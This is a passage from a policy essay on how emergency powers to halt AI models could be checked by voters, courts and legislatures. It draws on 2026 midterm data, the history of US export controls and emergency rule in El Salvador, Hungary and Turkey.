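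If voters treat AI in the same way, a president gains little by hiring testers or writing release standards in advance. He may then face a dangerous model with no ordinary procedure ready, and need an emergency power. It is less clear that voters would reward him for using it. In the disaster study, they rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as compensation for farmers, but not money for clearing debris, and shutting down a model involves no payment to individuals.

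Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do value preparation. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. A governor gained 3.3 times as much support from increasing prevention spending as from increasing relief spending, even though respondents were told that he had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it.

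Referendum results were consistent with the surveys. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 referendums about disaster preparedness on general-election ballots, and voters approved 82 percent of them. Over a similar period, voters approved 75 percent of the general-election referendums that legislatures proposed on all subjects.

The two studies can be reconciled, because the survey told people exactly what each governor had done, whereas real voters rarely hear about a flood barrier that works. Voters may well value preparation and still fail to reward it. An administration can't get much credit for preparations it keeps secret, so it has a political reason to publish the AI testing framework.

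### Rallies behind a leader

A crisis can make a leader more popular before anyone knows whether he has handled it well. The political scientist John Mueller described this "rally round the flag" effect in a 1970 study of presidents from Truman to Johnson. He looked at specific, dramatic international events that directly involved the president. In September 2001, George W. Bush's Gallup approval rating rose from 51 percent just before the attacks to 90 percent within two weeks.

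Rallies in a president's approval fade, and some crises barely produce one. George H. W. Bush reached 89 percent approval after the Gulf War in 1991 and lost the election the next year. The political scientist Richard Brody argued that rallies depend heavily on the opposition. At the start of a crisis, opposition politicians often know too little to criticise the president, so the public mostly hears support for him. Approval falls once they begin to disagree in public.

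Secret evidence could therefore prolong a rally in public support after an AI attack, because opposition members who haven't seen it would be taking a risk by questioning an order. The June order, by contrast, didn't follow a visible attack, and Anthropic disputed it the same day. Even a war doesn't guarantee lasting support. In exit polls reported by CBS News (2026), most midterm voters thought Trump's decision to take military action against Iran was wrong.

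### How much AI mattered in the midterms

In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

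These figures show that AI mattered in the election, but not that it decided the result. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. In its broader exit-poll analysis, the network called the election a referendum on Trump, with the economy and the cost of living as prominent issues. In Wisconsin, voters in a Marquette poll strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

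People also opposed data centres for very different reasons. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent of all respondents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned environmental harm, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry.

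Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. People who already disliked Trump may have adopted his opponents' view of data centres, so this doesn't prove that the issue changed their votes. None of these results show what voters thought of the June order, or who they think should be able to stop a model.

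### The data-centre ballot measures

Voters expressed much clearer views on data centres. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. More than half of the measures were in Ohio.

Many of these measures were narrower than the bans most headlines described. Some applied only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, and others lasted for a limited period, such as 180 days. One of the strictest was in Kansas. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that it prohibits, for ten years, data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can reverse it.

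These votes met the conditions that the June order mostly did not meet. Residents could read the proposed rule, picture the building and vote before construction, none of which voters can do when an order is secret. They also controlled the result directly, instead of choosing between candidates who also disagreed about other issues.

The measures limit where companies can build data centers but don't restrict which models they release. Enough such measures could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, though a developer might build in another state instead.

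### Campaign money on both sides

Two groups of political funds spent heavily on the midterms. Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation, and Leading the Future wanted light federal rules. The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit. Two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided when those figures were reported.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
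|---|---|---|
| Backers include | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor Marc Andreessen |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was in June, when Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. It also spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who unexpectedly lost the Senate race in South Carolina.

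Campaign spending didn't always secure agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. A spokesman for the group pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That threshold makes access to lawmakers more valuable for blocking a law than for passing one.

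Developers had a direct interest in the result. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic was helping to elect people who might write the rules for blocking its own and its competitors' models. Brockman was helping to fund the group on the other side. Both groups spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election.

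### What the winners promised

Several winners want the government to forbid more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of their plans:

- Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, would ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors. He also wants an independent safety agency.
- William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, called for a pause in AI development.
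- Scott Wiener, the author of several California AI laws, wants federal safety standards that outsiders verify, with fines for developers who violate them.
- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat already in the House, reportedly plans to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until the government has a set of safeguards in place.

Senator Bernie Sanders argued in early December that AI development should be considered a national emergency, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If Trump declared such an emergency, he could claim powers that Democrats have spent two years trying to take away from him.

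There was also pressure against stronger controls. Trump still opposes a slowdown, and Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat backed by Leading the Future, stressed innovation and competitiveness after his victory. Democrats can't override a veto without Republican votes. AP found no clear consensus on which proposals could become law.

Public opinion favours some restraint on AI. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. People who hold that view might welcome an order shutting down a model, even if the evidence for it were weak. A legislator who wins an election on AI safety therefore does not necessarily have a reason to limit emergency powers.

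The change of majorities may still produce better limits. Any new power Democrats approve would go to Trump until January 2029, which gives them a reason to demand evidence, court review and an end date. But the first reported effort concerned the scope of regulation. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to require more disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, and might proceed without her Republican co-author.

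### Using access to influence an election

Elections can't reliably limit a power that officials use to win them. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model. The think tank also imagines a president who blocks one company's model but lets a competitor in which his family has invested release its own. No public evidence shows that either has happened.

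The means of doing this are less hypothetical. In June the government chose who could use Mythos and knew who was using GPT-5.6 during its limited launch, which lasted about twelve days. A party with a stronger model for the last fortnight of a campaign could use it to test advertisements, analyse voter data or look for weaknesses in its own computer systems. The advantage would probably be small if both parties already had good models, and much larger if the new model was far ahead of them.

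Officials could also use approvals to punish political donors. In June, the government restricted both Anthropic, which funded one side of the AI campaign, and OpenAI, whose president funded the other, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of punishing one side's donors. But a company waiting for approval might quietly stop giving to the administration's opponents without anyone asking it to, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing that from an ordinary change of plan.

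Congress could reduce these risks by requiring the government to publish which organisations it has approved for early access, and to offer both national parties the same access on the same day. It could also require officials who restrict a model shortly before an election to show their evidence to members of both parties at the same time. None of this would require the government to publish its classified hacking tests.

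## How temporary controls become permanent

Courts, Congress and voters can all end an emergency power, but somebody has to make the effort. Meanwhile, the power may gain a staff, a budget and companies that profit from it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, but the export-licensing system behind it, which began as a wartime measure in 1940, now has no end date.

### The ratchet effect and its critics

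In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that governments grow during a crisis and shrink only partly afterwards, a tendency he calls the ratchet effect. Higgs writes in *Government Growth* that wartime powers remain in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, such as New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. Opinions change too, and many Americans who had opposed big government in 1930 came to accept it after fifteen years of depression and war. Spending in some countries fits this pattern. British government spending rose from 12.7 percent of GDP in 1913 to 26.2 percent in 1920 and 30 percent in 1937.

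Sweden didn't fight in the Second World War, but it prepared to, and its government spending jumped by 25 percentage points of national output, not far behind the American jump of 35. Bryan Caplan cites these figures in Econlib's *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered* to answer an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen that he had at first found convincing. Cowen had pointed out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world.

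Caplan's reply shows that Sweden had a crisis, but not that the crisis made its government permanently large. In the figures Higgs uses, Swedish government spending rose from 31 percent of GDP in 1960 to 60 percent in 1980, a period of peace. Crises probably explain part of the growth of government, with a good deal due to other causes.

This argument about totals is of little use for AI, because a government can hold the power to shut down models while spending almost nothing on it. Higgs himself distinguishes a government's size from its scope (how many matters it tries to control) and from its power to coerce. The histories of particular powers are better evidence of whether such powers outlast the danger.

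### Export licensing, 1940 to 2026

The closest precedent is the export control system Commerce used in June. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) traces it to 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. Congress added civilian goods in 1942. After the war, Congress announced a general policy of eliminating emergency controls but kept extending the export controls for limited periods.

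Congress's reasons for controlling exports changed over time. At first it feared that demand from war-damaged countries would push up American prices. By 1949 it also wanted to keep technology from the Soviet Union. The Export Control Act of that year was due to lapse in 1951, but Congress kept renewing it, largely unchanged, for almost twenty years. Officials kept the power to control exports after that, but they did not always use it severely, and later laws were more relaxed. A 1969 act, for instance, required officials to tell exporters why they had refused a licence.

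From the 1970s, Congress often missed deadlines for renewing the export control statute. When the statute lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. His successors did the same under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The whole licensing system depended on declared emergencies between 1994 and 2018, except for ten months.

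The last of these began on 17 August 2001, when President George W. Bush declared a national emergency over the threat from "the expiration of the Export Administration Act of 1979", which Congress had failed to renew. He had a sensible reason to act, since controls on weapons-related technology could otherwise have lapsed overnight. But his declaration also relieved Congress of pressure to legislate. The rules and export licences stayed in force, and presidents renewed the emergency every August for the next 17 years.

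Congress finally passed ECRA in 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. Unlike earlier export statutes, it has no expiry date. A transition provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4826, kept existing rules, orders and licences in force. ECRA also required the president to set up a process for controlling "emerging and foundational technologies", and Commerce cited that part of the act against Anthropic eight years later. The emergency system therefore became ordinary law and expanded. This isn't an abuse in itself, because Congress voted for it and a permanent statute is a more honest basis for a permanent system than an emergency in name only.

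Yet the 2001 emergency also continued. In August 2018, the month ECRA became law, President Trump renewed it because "the Congress has not renewed" the old act, according to the notice reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2018). In Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2024), President Biden instead based the renewal on certain sanctions left over from the 1979 act, which ECRA had told presidents to carry out under IEEPA. The U.S. House of Representatives printed another notice of the same title in August 2026, 25 years after the emergency began and eight years after Congress passed the law whose absence had been the reason for it.

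### How long American emergencies last

Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies that presidents had declared under the Act by 24 June 2026. Based on the list's dates, presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them in the previous twelve months. Of those 47, the median emergency dated from April 2015, and ten dated from 2001 or earlier. Other counts differ slightly, partly because presidents sometimes neither renew an emergency nor formally end it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* found 48 in the summer of 2025.

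The oldest US national emergency still in effect is the one President Carter declared in November 1979, after Iranian students seized American hostages in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extends the emergency for another year because relations "have not yet normalized" and the United States is still implementing the 1981 agreements. The settlement that ended the original crisis is now part of the reason for continuing the emergency. In September, Trump also renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

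In a simple model, how long a power lasts depends heavily on how likely each annual review is to end it. Suppose each review ends the power with probability *q*, regardless of how earlier reviews turned out. The power then survives *n* reviews with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 0.1, it has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.9^10). If *q* is 0.5, the chance is about one in a thousand.

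| Chance that a review ends the power | Survives 1 review | Survives 5 | Survives 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 82% | 66% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

The first row is close to the American record. The emergencies on the Brennan Center's list, excluding six whose status is unclear, had been in force for a combined total of about 860 years by June 2026. In that time 38 had ended, lapsed or been replaced, a rate of a little over 4 percent a year.

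Emergencies ended at a rate of about 9 percent a year during their first two years and 3 percent a year after that. The rate may have dropped because agencies and companies adapt to an old emergency and then defend it, or because the easy cases end early and only the hard ones remain. Most of these emergencies also support foreign sanctions, which few Americans oppose, so a domestic AI order that angered customers might well end sooner.

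More frequent reviews help only if officials take them seriously. H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would require a new finding every 90 days, about four a year. If each review had a 10 percent chance of ending an order, the order would have a 66 percent chance of lasting a year and a 1.5 percent chance of lasting ten. But if officials treated the reviews as paperwork and the chance fell to 1 percent, four reviews a year would be about as weak as the annual American review.

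### Agencies and licence holders

Officials and companies can change the odds that a temporary control becomes permanent by what they do between reviews. In 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed 32,993 licence applications for physical goods and refused just over 1 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. A bureau that does this work daily has trained staff, files and forms that it can quickly extend to a new technology. It also has a budget to defend. Its expertise can be a good reason to keep a power, so outsiders find it hard to tell when officials are mainly protecting their jobs.

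Operation Warp Speed was the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. According to research described by the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank where Higgs was a senior fellow, partnerships between agencies outlasted the programme because the government kept funding vaccine production after the emergency. But people were still catching Covid-19, so this is weak evidence of a ratchet.

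Legislators also find new uses for old powers. Congress has repeatedly widened the meaning of "national defense" in the Defense Production Act, so a temporary Korean War statute can now help with many kinds of emergency. But the act has also shrunk in some respects, as LawAI notes that Congress let four of its seven original parts lapse.

Licensing creates a second group of defenders, the people who already hold licences. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about forty years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. In one of them, Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 but began again in 2013. Barbers who have paid for training have a strong reason to lobby against competitors who haven't, while customers who pay slightly more for a haircut have almost no reason to lobby.

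A frontier AI licence could have similar effects. Once a developer has paid for secure facilities, auditors and compliance lawyers, it loses an advantage if newcomers are allowed to enter the market without them. But unlike a licensed barber, AI developers also suffer from delay, and OpenAI plainly disliked waiting to launch GPT-5.6. Publishers of open models and large business customers could also afford to lobby against a licence. Congress has ended a major licensing system before. In 1978 it deregulated air routes over the objections of most big airlines, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had decided which airlines could fly each route, closed at the end of 1984.

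### Sunset clauses in the Patriot Act and in France

Congress gave 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions an expiry date of 31 December 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and set a new expiry date for the other two. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, section 215, let investigators demand business records. Congress then extended both several times, along with a 2004 provision on suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

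In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the provisions next came up for renewal, in 2015, they lapsed briefly, and Congress restored them only after banning that practice. They lapsed again in March 2020, and the House and Senate failed to agree on a bill to revive them that year. Officials could still use them in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

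The sunset clauses removed two of the 16 provisions after more than 18 years. The first deadline mattered most, because Congress then permanently gave up its chance to review the other 14. The later deadlines had more effect once the public knew what the government had been doing.

Temporary powers can also become permanent when a legislature moves them into ordinary law, as happened in France. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015. It let officials search homes without a judge's approval and confine people to their homes without charging them. Parliament extended it six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had signed a law that put milder versions of several measures into ordinary law. A judge now had to approve home searches, and officials could restrict a suspect's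 movements to a municipality but not to a house. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

Macron's supporters could fairly say that France had ended its emergency and added safeguards, and his critics could just as fairly say that ordinary law now allowed things that had required an emergency two years before. The new law was less harsh than the emergency powers it replaced, but it did not depend on a finding that France was in exceptional danger.

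### Powers that did end

Pandemic powers have a better record of ending. President Obama's 2009 emergency over H1N1 influenza lapsed because nobody renewed it. The American Covid-19 emergency ended in April 2023, after three years. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 set a two-year limit on most of its temporary provisions, and ministers let most of those still in force expire in March 2022. Restrictions on daily life were burdensome and visible to nearly everyone, and people could see when the danger had receded. An order against one AI model might be less visible, and the danger it addresses might never clearly recede.

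Some emergency powers return after they end. Biden ended Trump's emergencies over the southern border and the International Criminal Court in 2021, and Trump declared new ones in 2025. A 2020 emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid lapsed, but according to Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент*, Trump declared another on the same subject on 27 August 2026.

### What survived the June order

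Taken alone, the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a counterexample to the ratchet. Commerce had no deadline for lifting it and no legal obligation to do so, but the order ended in less than three weeks. Users had lost a popular product, Anthropic could offer a fix, and no agency had been built around keeping the two models offline.

Commerce's power did not change. ECRA never expires, and because the customer's lawsuit ended when the order did, no court decided whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A future Secretary can send the same letter with the same legal theory and cite June as a precedent.

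The order may also have changed how developers behave. The Center for American Progress calls it an "implicit threat for all future frontier AI models", and Kessler's July testimony supports that reading. The limited GPT-5.6 launch and the unpublished August framework both came after the letter.

The order was only partly responsible for this, because Trump had ordered the framework ten days before Lutnick signed the letter. Some form of informal review was coming anyway, and the letter probably made companies take it more seriously. That effect has no expiry date and Congress can't repeal it, because companies remember what happened to their competitor.

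### What makes an expiry date real

*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) urges Congress to use its present opportunity to begin limiting emergency powers. An expiry date does little to limit a power that a president can renew by notice, as under the National Emergencies Act. It works much better if the legislature must vote to renew the power.

The history of export controls suggests that an expiration date for an emergency power must also cover other powers that officials could use in its place. Congress repeatedly let its export statute expire, and each time the president used another law to do the same thing. If an AI shutdown power expired while Commerce could still send "is informed" letters, officials would lose very little.

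Orders issued under an emergency power need an end date too, because otherwise old suspensions can continue after the power expires, as Patriot Act investigations did after 2020. Congress should also vote on each measure separately, so that it can renew a useful testing requirement without also renewing an unnecessary seizure power. Before the vote, officials should have to publish how often they used the power, against whom and with what result, withholding only the technical details that would help an attacker. Without the Snowden disclosures, Congress might well have renewed section 215 unchanged in 2015.

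A strict expiry date, like Ackerman's rising majorities for renewal, could end a power while the danger remains. Congress could reduce that risk by voting on renewal well before the power ends and having an ordinary licensing procedure ready to take over the cases that still matter.

Congress could start by making any "is informed" letter about an AI model lapse after 60 days unless the Commerce Department has followed it with a public rule, as it often does. This would stop a private letter from becoming a permanent ban. It would have made no difference in June, because the order lasted 18 days, less than any reasonable time limit.

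## Emergency rule in states with weak courts and parliaments

In a weak-check state, courts, legislators and voters rarely overrule the executive. American emergencies can last for decades, but a president who declares one still risks losing in court or at the polls. Comparative research has found that emergencies and democratic decline often occur together in states with weaker checks, though it is much less certain that one causes the other. Governments have used emergency powers this way in El Salvador, Hungary and Turkey. None of those emergencies concerned AI, but the same kind of government has also used licences against broadcasters and websites.

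### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They describe their method in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), which covers an earlier version of the study. They measured erosion with data from the V-Dem Institute, which draws on ratings from more than 3,000 experts. The data contained 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. The estimate accounted for factors such as economic development and inequality.

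The 75 percent increase is relative. If a democracy without an emergency had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in a given year (an invented number), an emergency would raise that chance to 3.5 percent. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. But of the democracies where an emergency coincided with a significant decline, 86 percent eventually collapsed.

A leader who intends to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency, so emergencies and democratic decline would occur together even if emergency powers did no harm. A coup attempt can also lead to both. Controlling for wealth and inequality doesn't solve this problem, because neither measures what a leader intends. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) acknowledged the problem, calling emergencies a potential symptom of a sick democracy that may also speed up its decline. The estimate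 in that edition was 59 percent, which is a reason to treat both figures as approximate.

Natural disasters offer a partial test because politicians cannot plan them. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, which covers consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018, found no link between disaster emergencies and democratic decline, but did find one for emergencies over domestic, man-made events. This suggests that a leader's motives, or the political crisis itself, explain much of the pattern. Abuse was also less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

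IGCC's *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test*, which covers nearly 100 democracies, is less reassuring. It reports that repeated disasters could cause democratic backsliding, especially in less capable states, mainly because emergency measures proved difficult to reverse. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, because consolidated democracies are better able to give up such powers. On terrorism, the law review essay *Terrorism and democratic recession* tentatively blames the growth of repressive state agencies and populist politics more than emergency powers.

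### Whether constitutional rules help

Bjørnskov and Voigt scored the emergency rules in each constitution on six features. Three describe how easily the executive can declare an emergency, and three describe the powers it gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media. They then compared how many people died in natural disasters with how many were affected, using data from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011.

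Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died where the government gained more emergency powers, and that this result came mainly from the power to suspend rights. In severe disasters, governments with more emergency powers also committed more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that most governments use the powers for purposes other than saving lives.

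Studying disasters avoids the problem that leaders can choose when a crisis happens, but countries with different constitutions may still differ in other ways. For example, a country that gives its executive sweeping powers may also have corrupt building inspectors, which could raise the death toll. The results were much the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, which is odd if using the powers caused the deaths. The study is therefore better evidence that sweeping powers don't help than that they cause deaths.

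Constitutional rules seem to restrain leaders least in political crises. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more disaster emergencies when the rules make it easy, but they found no such effect after political turmoil. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and identified 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their constitutions. Carefully defining when emergency powers apply in an AI law would therefore probably restrain officials least in the states where they are most likely to abuse those powers.

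### The pandemic

Covid-19 gave almost every government a reason to use emergency measures at the same time. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) checked the responses of 144 countries between March 2020 and June 2021 against international standards. It scored seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, abusive enforcement and limits on the legislature or the media. The table sorts countries by their worst score.

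| Worst violations | Democracies | Non-democracies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 |
| Minor | 22 | 8 |
| Moderate | 21 | 36 |
| Major | 14 | 30 |

About half of the democracies committed moderate or major violations, compared with 88 percent of the non-democracies. This doesn't prove that the emergency made any country less democratic. When judging limits on reporting, the researchers also considered the general state of the media, so a government that already censored the press could score badly without doing anything new.

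Violations became less common over time, and Kolvani and colleagues concluded that the worst fears for democracy had not come true. Even so, 98 governments placed major limits on the media at some point. Zimbabwe criminalized false reporting about Covid-19 and then used the law against critics. A third of all countries had emergency measures with no time limit, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2021* (2021).

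The violations also did not appear to save lives. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) found no relationship between these violations and reported Covid-19 deaths. Repressive governments may hide deaths, but that would make their record look better than it was.

Courts in some poor countries restrained their governments during the Covid-19 pandemic. In Lesotho, the High Court ruled in April 2020 that the prime minister had illegally dissolved parliament a month earlier, and parliament reconvened. Malawi's courts stopped a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, the courts ruled three times against arbitrary arrests under President Nayib Bukele's Covid-19 rules, but he defied them and, as Kolvani and colleagues put it, "orchestrated a purge" of the judges in May 2021.

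### El Salvador since 2022

Ten months after that purge, gangs murdered 62 people in a single day. The Legislative Assembly, which Bukele's party controls, declared a state of exception on 27 March 2022. According to La Nación's *Congreso salvadoreño aprueba nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026), police can hold suspects for 15 days instead of 72 hours before a hearing, and tap phones without a court order. Detainees lost the right to a lawyer and the right to be told why they were arrested.

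El Salvador's constitution limits each suspension of rights to 30 days but allows renewals while the original causes persist. On 24 November 2026 the Assembly approved the 57th renewal, which runs until 26 December. Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026) reports that 57 deputies voted in favour and one against. The Assembly skipped committee debate, as it had in October. The renewal rule is close to what reformers want for the United States, since the power lapses every month unless legislators approve it. But it has not restrained Bukele, because his party holds nearly all the seats.

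The Salvadoran government's reasons for renewing its state of emergency also make it hard to imagine an end. According to Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026), the government credits the emergency with a sustained fall in murders and argues that it must continue because gangs still recruit children and send encrypted messages. If both a fall in crime and any remaining crime count as reasons to renew, the emergency could continue whatever the crime figures are.

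The benefits appear large. By official count, El Salvador had 1,263 days without a homicide during the emergency, or roughly three days in four. Infobae's *El Salvador suma una nueva extensión de régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that in March a deputy from Bukele's party cited a CID Gallup poll in which 95 percent of people supported the president's security policies. Elections are therefore unlikely to stop the emergency soon.

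The harm falls on a minority. Police have arrested more than 93,000 people, but courts have convicted only about 12,500. Bukele has said that the authorities released 8,000 innocent people. Amnesty International counted at least 470 deaths in custody by July 2026 and reported torture and the criminalisation of government critics, according to Prensa Libre's *Vigente desde 2022* (2026). A local legal aid group puts the deaths at 580 and says that 94 percent of those who died did not fit the profile of a gang member, according to Diario Co Latino's *Nuevas Ideas prórroga régimen de excepción un mes más* (2026).

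### Hungary from 2015 to 2026

Hungary's emergencies overlapped. In 2015 Viktor Orbán's government created a migration emergency by ordinary statute. In March 2020 it responded to Covid-19 by declaring a "state of danger", the constitution's term for an emergency in which the government can rule by decree. Parliament initially set no end date for those powers. The government ended this state of danger in June but declared another in November.

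In May 2022, as the Covid-19 emergency was about to expire, Hungary's parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger. Orbán declared one the same day over the war in Ukraine. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a five-country study, these emergencies often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis. In February 2022, for example, the government used the Covid-19 emergency to restrict a teachers' strike.

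*Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that rule by decree under the war emergency ended on 14 May 2026, after voters defeated Orbán and elected Péter Magyar's Tisza party on 12 April. Orbán had governed by decree for most of six years and still lost, so emergency rule doesn't always make a leader impossible to remove.

The emergency measures outlasted the power used to make them. Orbán's government had issued more than 170 decrees under the war emergency. According to Digi24's *„Ne întoarcem la normalitate.” Noul guvern ungar anunţă încheierea stării de urgenţă* (2026), parliament passed a law on 9 May that turned the emergency decrees into permanent legislation. This avoided the confusion that cancelling them all overnight could have caused. Parliament can now change any of them by an ordinary vote, but they will remain in force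 until it does.

The migration emergency also outlived Orbán's government. It was due to expire in September, but the Russian news site Life.ru reported that Hungary had extended it to 31 December. In November the European Commission welcomed new safeguards but found the country's rule-of-law reforms incomplete, according to EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026).

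### Turkey from 2016 to 2018

Part of Turkey's army attempted a coup on 15 July 2016, and some 250 people died resisting it. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government responded five days later by declaring a state of emergency. Parliament approved it and then renewed it seven times, for three months each.

Turkey's state of emergency let the government issue decrees with the force of law. According to Good Authority, the government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut 1,500 civil groups. In October 2016 the Constitutional Court held that it had no power to review emergency decrees. The court had already dismissed two of its own judges, who were in detention. The government later set up a commission to hear appeals from people it had dismissed. By early 2023 the commission had decided about 127,000 cases and accepted roughly one in seven.

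In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved a new constitution that moved most executive power to the presidency. Erdoğan won the presidential election of June 2018 and let the emergency expire in July. By then he could issue many decrees under the new constitution, and parliament soon passed a law that kept several of the emergency powers for another three years.

Turkey's democratic decline began before the coup attempt, as Erdoğan tightened his control over the courts and the media, but the emergency probably made it much faster. Without the emergency, the government would have struggled to dismiss 140,000 people in two years, because each could have demanded a hearing.

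South Korea shows how much checks on emergency rule depend on people who are able and willing to defy it. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and ordered soldiers to seize the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Israel Democracy Institute credits large crowds, parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces with helping them do so. Its study compared only countries that had become less democratic, so it shows how leaders use emergencies but not how often emergencies lead to democratic decline.

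### Licences for broadcasters and websites

A government that controls licences can silence a critic without declaring an emergency, sometimes by just letting a permit expire. In December 2006 President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela announced that RCTV, the country's oldest private television channel, would lose its licence because it had supported a coup against him. The licence ran out in May 2007, and a state channel took over the frequency. Venevisión, another private channel that had been hostile to Chávez during the coup, had since softened its coverage, and the government renewed its licence. In 2015 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Venezuela had punished RCTV for its opinions and ordered the government to restore the frequency. Venezuela's Supreme Court declared the ruling unenforceable.

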